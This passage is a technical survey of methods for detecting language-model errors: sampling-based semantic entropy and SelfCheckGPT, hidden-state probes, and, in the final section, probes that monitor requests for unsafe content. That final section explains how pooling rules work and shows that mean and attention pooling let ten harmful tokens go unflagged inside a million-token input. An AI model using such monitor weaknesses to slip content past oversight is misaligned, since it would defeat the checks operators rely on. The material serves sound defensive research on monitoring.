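Suppose that six of ten answers name Canberra as Australia's capital, three name Sydney and one names Melbourne. The groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, so the semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats. It would be 0 if all ten answers named the same city and 2.30 if each named a different one. The six Canberra answers could each be worded differently without changing the result. The score applies to the question rather than to any one answer, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would both get 0.90.

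### Counting answers or weighting them

The example only counts answers, so this version, called discrete semantic entropy, needs just their text and also works on hosted models. The original version needs logprobs because it weights each answer by its sequence probability, which Farquhar and colleagues calculate from the length-normalised logprob. It adds up the probabilities within each group and divides by the total for all groups. If each Canberra answer has a probability of 0.5, each Sydney answer 0.4 and the Melbourne answer 0.2, the groups' shares become 0.68, 0.27 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 0.76.

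Weighting the answers by their logprobs adds little to simply counting them. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared them on five models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four sets of questions, and the estimated group probabilities were nearly identical on average. This is probably because a model draws its more probable answers more often, so the counts already contain most of the information. The weighted version did work better when a very rare answer appeared too often in the sample by chance. However, *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that sequence probabilities can be highly sensitive to perturbations of the model.

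The number of samples matters more than the weighting. McCabe and colleagues found that both versions underestimate the entropy with ten samples, because the model could also give answers that those ten missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from a small catch. One of their formulas estimates the number of distinct meanings as

$$\hat{S} = \frac{k\,n}{n-f_1}$$

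where $n$ is the number of samples, $k$ the number of groups and $f_1$ the number of groups with only one member. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings.

McCabe and colleagues combined this formula with an estimate based on the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers, and used the result to correct the entropy. For Llama 3.1 8B on biomedical questions, the correction cut the mean squared error from 1.68 to 0.80, taking the weighted entropy of 100 samples as the true value. The estimated number of meanings predicted wrong answers better than either version of semantic entropy. It ranked near the top of the methods tested, along with kernel language entropy, which doesn't sort answers into groups. *SENECA* (2026) describes that method as building a graph of how strongly the answers in each pair entail one another, then computing an entropy from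 the graph.

### The original tests

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took 400 test questions from each of five sets: trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the passages that accompany some questions because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer.

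Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. P(True) reached 0.698, even though its prompt included solved examples and the model's other sampled answers. Entropy over exact wordings reached 0.691, and a classifier trained on hidden states reached 0.687. Semantic entropy's AUROC also varied little between models, from 0.78 to 0.81. The test counted every wrong answer as an error, including those a model gives consistently, so the figures probably understate how well semantic entropy detects confabulations alone.

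Some of its mistakes come from the grouping. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The algorithm put these in separate groups and so flagged a correct answer. *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that the grouping threshold and the choice of entailment model can change the results considerably.

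Long texts must first be split into claims that can be checked separately, since two biographies of the same person may cover different facts without disagreeing. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of which were false. A language model then wrote six questions that each claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. Each claim's score was the average semantic entropy over its six questions. GPT-4 did not return logprobs at the time, so they used the discrete version, which beat both P(True) and directly asking whether the claim was likely to be true. Each claim requires 18 new answers, and the researchers identify poorly aimed questions as the main source of errors.

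### SelfCheckGPT and self-consistency

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) checks long texts without writing questions. It samples 20 more replies to the same prompt and compares each sentence of the audited reply with every sample. In one variant, an inference model estimates the probability that a sample contradicts the sentence, and the average over the samples is the score. In another, a chat model classifies each sample as supporting the sentence or not. If 14 of the 20 samples don't support it, the score is 0.7. A variant that needs much less computation finds which word of the sentence occurs least often across all the replies.

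They tested these variants on 238 encyclopaedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators had labelled 73% of the 1,908 sentences as partly or wholly false. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that belong to the target class, and recall is the share of that class that the detector finds. Unlike with the AUROC, random guessing gets a score equal to the target class's share of all sentences.

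| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding accurate sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.730 | 0.270 |
| GPT-3's mean negative logprob | 0.832 | 0.540 |
| GPT-3's lowest token probability | 0.875 | 0.505 |
| SelfCheckGPT, rarest word | 0.856 | 0.585 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference model | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| SelfCheckGPT, chat model | 0.934 | 0.671 |

The two best variants therefore beat the generator's own token probabilities using only text. The chat-model variant takes a lot of computation, because checking eight sentences against 20 samples requires 160 judgments. Manakul and colleagues found that four samples did almost as well as 20, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.78 between the passage scores and human ratings. Giving the checker the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the correlation to 0.86, so an auditor who has a trustworthy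 source should use it. *SelfCheck-Eval* develops the variant that needs little computation by treating words with very similar meanings as the same word.

Self-consistency began as a way to improve answers to reasoning problems. The model solves a problem several times, and the user keeps the most common final answer. The share of samples that disagree with that answer can also serve as an error score. For groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.4. It doesn't reflect how the dissenting answers divide, so groups of 6 and 4 have the same score as groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, although their entropies are 0.67 and 1.23. For numbers and multiple-choice answers, a program can compare the answers directly, without an inference model.

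### Cost, and an attempt to skip the grouping

*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that computing semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single generation, and instead trains probes to predict the entropy from hidden states. Grouping the answers adds to the computation needed for sampling. If all ten answers differ, the algorithm compares 45 pairs in both directions, which takes 90 entailment checks. In a University of Oxford announcement, Yarin Gal, the senior author of the semantic entropy study, describes the extra computation as a minor drawback where reliability matters.

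The method PRO, short for "probability only", by Nguyen and colleagues, removes the grouping but keeps the sampling. It generates ten answers, keeps the $K$ answers whose probabilities exceed a threshold $\alpha$, and computes

$$\mathrm{PRO} = -\log p_K - \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p_K}$$

where $p_1$ is the highest probability and $p_K$ the lowest one kept. Any answer outside the $K$ has a probability of at most $p_K$, so the formula gives a lower bound on the entropy over all possible answers. With $K = 1$, it reduces to the negative logprob of the most likely answer.

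The proof assumes that the $K$ answers are all different, but the paper's examples include repeats. When Gemma-7B was asked to name the sixth president of the United States, "John Quincy Adams" appeared three times, each with a probability of 0.455, and "John Adams" once with 0.159. With a threshold of 0.1, the formula gives an uncertainty score of 0.40. Counting the repeated name only once would give 1.36. The probabilities of the three copies add up to more than 1, so the lower bound doesn't hold here. The repetition still lowers the uncertainty score, so it works as a crude check for agreement.

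Nguyen and colleagues tested PRO on three question sets with five open models. Its average AUROC was 0.739, compared with 0.715 for the negative logprob of the most likely answer and 0.618 for semantic entropy. PRO was best or tied for best in 11 of the 15 combinations of question set and model. They chose $\alpha$ separately for each combination from about 100 labelled examples, and the best values ranged from 0.05 to 0.90. They suggest 0.4 for auditors without labels. The comparison probably puts semantic entropy at a disadvantage, because it relies on random draws and the answers came from diverse beam search, which is designed to make them differ. PRO's advantage of 0.024 over the single-answer score is modest given that it needs ten times as many answers.

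### Results on other tasks

Semantic entropy's 0.790 does not carry over to every task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) compares 46 uncertainty scores on three open models and four tasks: short factual questions, long factual answers, questions about things that don't exist, and replies that should stick to a supplied text. The seven scores with the highest average AUROC included the plain probability of the whole reply and a baseline that only counted the reply's tokens, but not semantic entropy.

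Most scores worked at least moderately well on the short questions, but many were close to guessing when used to judge whether a reply was faithful to a supplied text. For Llama 2 13B on that task, reply length had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any uncertainty score. Longer replies had more chances to include an unsupported statement. The scores' rankings on different tasks were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.09 to 0.13.

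Length may also explain some of semantic entropy's weakness. The replies in the faithfulness task averaged 194 tokens, and two passages that long rarely entail each other, so nearly every sample would form its own group. For auditors who have only text, Agnimo and colleagues suggest scores based on contradictions between samples, at least for short answers and long factual ones. The three models tested date from 2023, because the human labels for the faithfulness task exist only for older models. An auditor of a newer model would have to repeat the comparison.

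### Falsehoods that the model repeats

In Bono and colleagues' tests, models sometimes gave the same wrong answer in all ten runs and so appeared certain. All these methods share this weakness, which Farquhar acknowledged for semantic entropy in a University of Oxford (2024) announcement. Even if a model gives the same false answer only 95% of the time, all ten samples will agree on it in 60% of audits, and the semantic entropy will be exactly 0. This may be why semantic entropy did poorly on popular misconceptions in Ma and colleagues' tests. Post-training that pushes one answer's probability towards 1 should make the problem worse.

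The opposite error also occurs when a question has many correct answers, because variation among them can look like uncertainty. McCabe and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which also applies to token probabilities.

Rewording a question can expose some repeated falsehoods. In an example from *SAC3* (2023), a model answered that 3691 is not prime, although it is. When the researchers reworded the question, the same model answered that 3691 is prime, and so did a second model. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) samples programs from several models and pools their groups before computing the entropy. A second model helps only if it doesn't repeat the first one's mistake, and models trained on similar texts may well share common mistakes.

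## Detecting factual errors from hidden states

Comparing samples takes a lot of compute and misses falsehoods that the model repeats every time. Hidden states might help with both problems, because they hold much more information than the token probabilities and the model already computes them when it generates an answer. An auditor can train a probe on the hidden states from many true and false answers, then use it to estimate whether a new answer is false.

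### Building a probe

The auditor first needs labelled examples, usually thousands. The easiest way to get them is to ask the model questions with known answers. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) used 10,000 trivia questions for training and counted a reply as correct if it contained the reference answer. Rules like this mislabel some replies. For example, if the question is about Australia's capital, "Sydney, not Canberra" would be marked correct because it contains "Canberra". A probe trained on such labels learns from these errors too.

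The auditor then runs each answer through the model, saves the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, and fits a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a list of weights, one for each number in $h$, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is false. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce a loss, which is $-\log p$ for a false answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a true one. Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers and that training produced $w = (1.5, -2)$ and $b = -0.2$. For the hidden state $(0.8, -0.3)$, the sum is 1.2 + 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.6, and $p$ is 0.83. The loss is 0.18 if the answer was false and 1.78 if it was true.

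A probe for Qwen3-8B has 4,096 weights, enough to fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. Training therefore usually penalises large weights, and the auditor sets aside two groups of examples, using one to choose the layer and the threshold and the other to measure how well the finished probe works. Using the same examples for both would make the probe look better than it is.

### Which token, which layer, which classifier

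Many probes use the hidden state of the answer's last token, because it can contain information from all the earlier tokens. This works well for a short answer with one claim, but in a reply of several paragraphs, the last hidden state may contain little about a date near the beginning. Averaging the hidden states of all tokens covers the whole reply, but one wrong date then has little effect on the average, as also happens when averaging token probabilities. A probe that scores every token can show where the error is, but training it requires labels for parts of the text instead of whole answers.

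*Not One Belief* (2026) cites a study by Orgad and colleagues, which found that the signal is concentrated in the exact answer tokens, such as "Canberra" in a longer sentence. Zhou and colleagues avoid having to find these tokens by combining the hidden states of the tokens with the most uncertain predictions.

The best layer usually lies between the middle of the network and its end. Early layers deal mostly with the words themselves, and the last layers with predicting the next token. For Qwen3 models, Mrykhin and Malykh found a median best layer of 25 out of 36 in the 8B version and 57 out of 64 in the 32B version. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, later layers worked better for answers of a few words, while intermediate layers more often did best for full sentences. The researchers suggest that the next token in a long answer often depends on grammar rather than facts, so the last layers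 hold less of the relevant information.

A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. A multilayer probe is a small neural network, which can learn that one number matters only when another is high, but it can also learn more of the training set's quirks. The extra flexibility often helps little. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), the AUROCs of the two types differed by at most 0.01 in all 12 comparisons.

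*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports a larger advantage for multilayer probes over linear ones, with AUROCs of 0.95 against 0.90 on long factual answers and 0.92 against 0.83 on trivia. On medical answers, however, the linear probe was slightly better. These results need caution because the accuracy column repeats the AUROC values to four decimal places, and perplexity has an AUROC of only 0.30 on trivia. Reversing the perplexity score would raise its AUROC to 0.70, so there may be a mistake in the scoring. It makes sense to start with a linear probe.

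### True and false sentences

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained SAPLMA, an early example of the approach, to tell true sentences from false ones. They assembled 6,084 sentences on six topics, most of them by filling templates from tables, so true and false sentences have the same form. For example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" is true, and swapping in the number from another row gives the false "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

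Azaria and Mitchell used a multilayer probe on the final token and always tested it on a topic it had not seen in training. At the best layer, the average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with 50% for guessing. Llama's results ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. They suspect that the training data contained more about cities.

The probe did worse on sentences that a model had written. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7B write 245 factual statements, which three people checked. With a threshold of 0.5, accuracy was 64% at best, and the probe rated about 70% of the statements as true, although only 49% were. When they used 30% of the statements to choose a better threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%. The best layer was the 28th, whereas it had been the 20th for the template sentences. A threshold and layer chosen on the template sentences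 would therefore have suited the model's own text poorly.

### Predicting disagreement

*Semantic Entropy Probes* replaces correctness labels with semantic entropy, which is computed from the model's own answers. For each training question, the researchers generated one low-temperature answer and saved its hidden state, then sampled ten more answers and computed their semantic entropy. They split the entropies into two classes at the cut-off that made the values within each class as similar as possible. For example, entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.3, 1.5 and 1.9 would split between 0.3 and 1.5. They then trained a linear probe to predict the class from the saved hidden state.

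Once the probe is trained, the auditor needs only one answer per question instead of eleven. The training questions don't need known answers. Across models and question sets, the probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95. They detected wrong answers less well than semantic entropy itself, but about as well as probes trained on correctness when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Even a probe that predicted semantic entropy perfectly would miss falsehoods that the model repeats from answer to answer, because semantic entropy misses them too.

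### Invented names and dates in long answers

Readers can't tell from a single score which parts of a reply of several paragraphs to check. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to score each token as the model generates it. They looked for invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

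To obtain labels, the researchers had models answer thousands of prompts asking for many specific details on topics including science, famous people and court cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then marked the entities in each reply and searched the web for evidence. Entities without support counted as hallucinated, including those where it found too little information to decide. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a second check, the researchers inserted 904 errors into paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The procedure caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These labeling errors limit what a probe can learn and how precisely researchers can measure its accuracy.

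An entity often spans several tokens, of which only one is wrong. In "born in 2002", the mistake may be only in the final "02". Early in training, the loss applies to every token, which gives the probe plenty of examples. It then shifts gradually to the highest-scoring token in each entity:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} w_i\,\mathrm{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i\in s} p_i\big)$$

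BCE is the logistic-regression loss described above, $y$ is the label, $p_i$ is the probe's score for token $i$, and $s$ is an entity. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside entities and 1 elsewhere, and $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1. The probe then has to give a high score to only one token in a false entity, but low scores to all the tokens in a true one.

Obeso and colleagues also trained probes with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to the model's layers so that the hidden states become easier to classify. They compared both types with scores based on token probabilities and sampling, on the same answers. These are the AUROCs:

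| Test set and Llama model | Perplexity | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, 8B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Long factual answers, 70B | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, 8B | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers, 70B | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers, 8B | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
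| Short trivia answers, 70B | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Mathematics, 70B | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Probes have the clearest advantage on long answers, where the linear probe beats every untrained score by at least 0.09. On short trivia answers from the 8B model, token entropy beats the linear probe, so an auditor with only token probabilities would lose little there.

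The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the probes were trained on thousands of labelled replies, while the other scores used no training data. A classifier trained on token probabilities would be a fairer comparison. *PARALLAX* (2026) includes one, which uses statistics such as the mean, minimum, variance and slope of a reply's logprobs and adds only 2 milliseconds. Anyone with labelled examples can train both a probe and this kind of classifier to see whether the hidden states improve detection.

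Even the best probe misses many hallucinated entities. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported entities, the LoRA probe for the 70B model found 72% of the hallucinated ones in long factual answers, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the model whenever a token's score passed a threshold. Without a probe, the 70B model attempted about 80% of the factual questions in SimpleQA and got fewer than 30% of those right. The probe raised the accuracy of the answers that remained, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, which the researchers consider impractical for real use.

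Focusing on entities can also miss errors that involve no invented entity, such as crediting a real scientist with another real scientist's discovery. But the labelling procedure sometimes marked longer phrases to capture such errors.

Unlike a linear probe, LoRA also changes what the model writes. Obeso and colleagues reduced this side effect by penalising changes to the model's token probabilities. With a suitable penalty, the 8B model's probabilities stayed almost the same and the AUROC was still 0.89. An auditor who scores finished texts can avoid the side effect by loading the adapters only for the audit.

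### Changing the input instead of the model

To build Prompt Embedding Probes, Mrykhin and Malykh keep the model's weights fixed, insert a few trainable vectors among the embeddings of the text, and train these vectors together with a linear probe. The vectors don't correspond to any words, but the model processes them like tokens, so they alter the hidden states of later tokens, as an added instruction would. With five vectors, a probe for Qwen3-8B has 5 × 4,096 + 4,096 + 1 = 24,577 trainable parameters.

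They tested three sizes of Qwen3 on trivia, school mathematics and multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives the AUROCs of an ordinary linear probe and of the new method (PEP):

| Questions | 0.6B, linear | 0.6B, PEP | 8B, linear | 8B, PEP | 32B, linear | 32B, PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Mathematics | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
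| Medicine | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

PEP was reliably better in eight of the nine cases. The exception was the smallest model on medical questions, where both methods performed close to chance. That model may have learned too little medicine for its hidden states to differ between right and wrong answers.

PEP takes much longer to train than an ordinary probe because it has to run the whole model again each time it adjusts the vectors, while an ordinary probe learns from saved hidden states. Training PEP took about 85 minutes on a data-centre graphics card for the 8B model on trivia, and about 27 hours for the 32B model on mathematics.

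### Predicting an error before the answer

A probe can also use the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model writes anything. *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that probes at this position predicted semantic entropy only slightly less well than probes at the end of the answer. In Mrykhin and Malykh's tests, PEP before the answer beat an ordinary linear probe after the answer in eight of nine cases. An operator could use such a score to decide whether to look up a source or decline the question before generating a reply.

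A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the prompt can only estimate how likely the model is to get the question right. That hidden state is the same whether the model goes on to write "Canberra" or "Sydney", so the probe can't tell which answer is wrong. Such probes work almost as well as probes that read the answer, which is a reason to question whether the latter measure the correctness of the answer itself.

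### Do models know when they are wrong?

When a probe succeeds, it shows that the hidden states contain some information that correlates with the labels in one dataset. That information could be the topic, the length, the wording or the type of question. A probe's success therefore doesn't establish on its own Azaria and Mitchell's conclusion that language models internally represent whether a statement is accurate.

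*Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that its probes for Llama 2 7B did extremely well on biomedical questions, even in the early layers. The researchers attributed this to the many yes-or-no questions in that dataset. Such questions tend to have low semantic entropy because they have few possible answers, so a probe could score well just by recognising them.

One control is to train the same classifier on a different model's representation of the text. Azaria and Mitchell did this with BERT, an older language model, and got an average accuracy of 54% on the template sentences. Wording alone is therefore unlikely to explain SAPLMA's 71% and 83%, although BERT probably also encodes fewer facts. On the sentences that OPT had written, the BERT classifier reached an AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.76 for the best probe, so the text alone gave some indication of whether a sentence was true.

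They also trained SAPLMA on randomly shuffled labels. Its accuracy on its training sentences was 62.5%, compared with 86.4% for the real labels. The classifier therefore couldn't simply have memorised the sentences. However, the test can't show whether it relied on wording or topic, because shuffling also breaks their link with the labels.

A third control is to change the input and check whether the probe's score changes as it should. *Semantic Entropy Probes* added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question. Llama 2 7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data included no questions with passages. This is good evidence that the probe responds to the model's uncertainty and not only to the type of question.

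Near-perfect results call for suspicion. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable* reports AUROCs of at least 0.998 on simple pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and the same sentence with "Berlin". The 400 test items came from only 78 facts, so some facts must have been repeated. Unless the researchers kept the facts used for training out of the test set, the probe could have recognised some of the answers from training. *PARALLAX* describes an artefact in a method that compares the hidden states just before and just after the answer. When researchers feed in a finished text, the "before" state can already encode the answer.

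*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) tests the claim most directly. It separates two kinds of error. A model that has learned almost nothing about an obscure person may guess her birthplace more or less at random. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong association between the two names, which helps it answer other questions correctly, such as where he taught law. Cheang and colleagues suspected that the second kind of error produces hidden states similar to those of correct recall.

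They gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 sentences to complete, built from facts in Wikidata. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as association-driven. Otherwise they classed it as unassociated. They then trained separate probes to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The AUROCs were as follows:

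| Score | Llama, unassociated errors | Llama, association-driven errors | Mistral, unassociated errors | Mistral, association-driven errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Answer's token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Subject's Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

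Page views detect unassociated errors almost as well as the probes do, without any access to the model. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on a typical set of questions may therefore mostly measure how much the model has learned about the subject. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states primarily reflect whether the model is recalling something it has learned, not whether the result is true.

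That conclusion is a little too strong. The sorting procedure selects the errors that most resemble correct answers in one respect, so part of the drop was to be expected, although other measurements that didn't depend on blocking attention showed the same resemblance. An AUROC of 0.69 is also well above the 0.49 for token probability, so the hidden states contain some information about these errors that the probabilities lack, but the signal is too weak to rely on. Methods that compare several samples also performed poorly on association-driven errors, so probes only partly make up for the weakness of sampling.

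Association-driven errors made up 16% of Llama's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects. Users probably ask about well-known subjects more often, so benchmarks full of obscure subjects may make probes look more useful than they are in practice.

Two further findings count against the idea that probes detect a model's private knowledge of its own mistakes. Obeso and colleagues found that probes worked nearly as well on other models' replies as on those of the model they were trained on, with AUROCs typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Not One Belief* also cites a study by Kumaran in which a hidden state after the answer encoded whether a Gemma model would later give that answer to a user or abstain. A probe that detects this readiness to answer could still be wrong about the facts. However, *Not One Belief* also cites Orgad and colleagues, who showed that a model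 may encode the right answer while writing a wrong one. Models therefore sometimes hold usable information about their errors, but a high AUROC alone doesn't show that a given probe has found it.

### Unfamiliar questions

Probes that rely on cues specific to one dataset work poorly on others. Mrykhin and Malykh trained probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of their three datasets and tested them on the third. The linear probe's AUROC was 0.55 on trivia, 0.51 on medicine and 0.57 on mathematics, and PEP's was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.52. Most of these scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Probes for the Qwen3 models of similar size reached 0.70 or more when training and test questions came from the same dataset.

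One reply is to train on something other than correctness. On unfamiliar datasets, *Semantic Entropy Probes* reports that its probes beat those trained on correctness by 0.02 to 0.11 AUROC, depending on the model and the length of the answers. The researchers suggest that a model's uncertainty is a property of the model itself, whereas correctness also depends on the outside world, so a correctness probe is more likely to learn shortcuts such as which subjects the model is bad at. (The paper describes the test inconsistently. In one place the probes train on one dataset and face the rest, and in another they train on all but one.)

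The other remedy is broader training data. Obeso and colleagues' probes did as well on long medical answers, which were not in the training data, as on new answers to the kinds of prompts they had trained on. Like the training answers, the medical answers were long and full of names and numbers. Performance fell more when the form of the answer changed. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, and adding more trivia did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones, so if an auditor can label only one kind of text, long answers are the better choice.

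Obeso and colleagues' linear probes reached an AUROC of about 0.85 on mathematics without any mathematical training data, which seems to contradict Mrykhin and Malykh's results. More varied training may explain the difference, but so may the length of the solutions. Obeso and colleagues gave each solution the score of its highest-scoring token, and a longer solution has more chances to contain a high score. If the models wrote longer solutions to the problems they got wrong, length alone would produce part of the AUROC. Computing the AUROC of the solutions' token counts would show how much.

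## Detecting unsafe content from hidden states and token probabilities

Long text is a bigger problem for probes that detect unsafe content than for probes that detect factual errors, because operators run unsafe-content probes on whatever users send, and some users send entire code repositories.

Unsafe content includes requests for help with cyberattacks and replies that explain how to make a weapon or reveal someone's personal data. Developers of the most capable models now routinely use a separate classifier to read requests or replies. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can double the cost of the service if the classifier is a language model as capable as the one it checks. A probe on the generator adds almost nothing to the cost. Anthropic already uses probes to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the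 user, according to *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth).

### Labelling harmful requests and replies

Developers train these probes on labelled texts, as they do probes for factual errors, but they assign the labels according to a policy instead of a reference answer. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to label because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled short prompts, both harmful and harmless. Asking how to attack a database counted as harmful, while asking how the 2017 Equifax breach happened did not. Harmless prompts that resemble attacks are called hard negatives. The researchers also included ordinary chat and coding requests, because these make up most of the traffic, and made-up conversations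 that either turned malicious after several turns or stayed harmless.

An operator who wants to know which conversations deserve attention can use a different label, "high-stakes". A question about a medical emergency is high-stakes without being harmful. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, Arrrlex, williambankes and colleagues (2025; cited in academic papers under the name of Alex McKenzie) trained probes to detect such conversations. These probes can only select conversations for a person or a larger model to read next.

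The operator must also decide whether to label requests or replies. A probe on the request can stop the model before it writes anything, but it will also flag harmful requests that the model would have refused. A probe on the reply classifies what the model writes and can stop it partway through. Kramár and colleagues tested only requests, so their error rates may not hold for replies.

Some unsafe content, such as a phone number, takes up only a few tokens of a reply. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, trained probes for personal data on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Some probes used the hidden states directly, while others used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each nonzero number tends to correspond to one recognisable concept, which can make it easier to see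 what a probe relies on.

### From token scores to one score

A probe usually gives each token a score, and the operator needs one score for the whole text. Combining them is called pooling. The simplest rule takes the mean over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w\cdot h_j$$

Suppose a probe gives ordinary tokens a score of −2 and harmful tokens a score of 6, and the operator flags any text whose mean score is above 0. A 20-token prompt with ten harmful tokens has a mean of 2, so the operator flags it. If the user pastes the same ten tokens into a million tokens of code, the mean is almost exactly −2 and the operator doesn't flag the text.

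Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but a single harmless token can then cause a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.01% for a 100-token prompt and 63% for a million-token prompt.

Two compromises require several high scores close together. Researchers at Anthropic proposed an exponential moving average, which updates a running score at each token and takes the highest value it reaches:

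$$m_j = \alpha\, s_j + (1-\alpha)\, m_{j-1}$$

Here $s_j$ is the token's score and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5, so half of the running score comes from the current token. The probes for high-stakes conversations instead averaged the scores in every fixed-length window and took the highest average.

Attention pooling lets the probe learn which tokens to count:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot y_j)\,(v\cdot y_j)}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot y_j)}$$

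In this formula, $y_j$ is the token's hidden state after a small neural network has transformed it, $v$ produces the token's score, and $q$ determines its weight. If $q\cdot y_j$ is 5 for harmful tokens and 0 for all others, each harmful token has 148 times the weight of an ordinary one. The ten harmful tokens then have 99% of the total weight in the 20-token prompt, but would have only 0.15% in a prompt of a million tokens.

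The table gives the pooled scores for three texts. The last column is for a harmless text in which one token scores 6 by chance and also gets the high weight under attention pooling.

| Pooling rule | Short prompt, ten harmful tokens | Million tokens, ten harmful | Million tokens, one stray score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Attention | 5.9 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Maximum | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
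| Moving average, highest value | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Ten-token window, highest mean | 6.0 | 6.0 | −1.2 |

Only the window gets all three right. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the moving average weights recent tokens so heavily that a single token can push it over the threshold.

Kramár and colleagues developed two further rules. MultiMax has several sets of weights, called heads, takes the highest token score under each head, and adds these maxima together. The other rule applies attention within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

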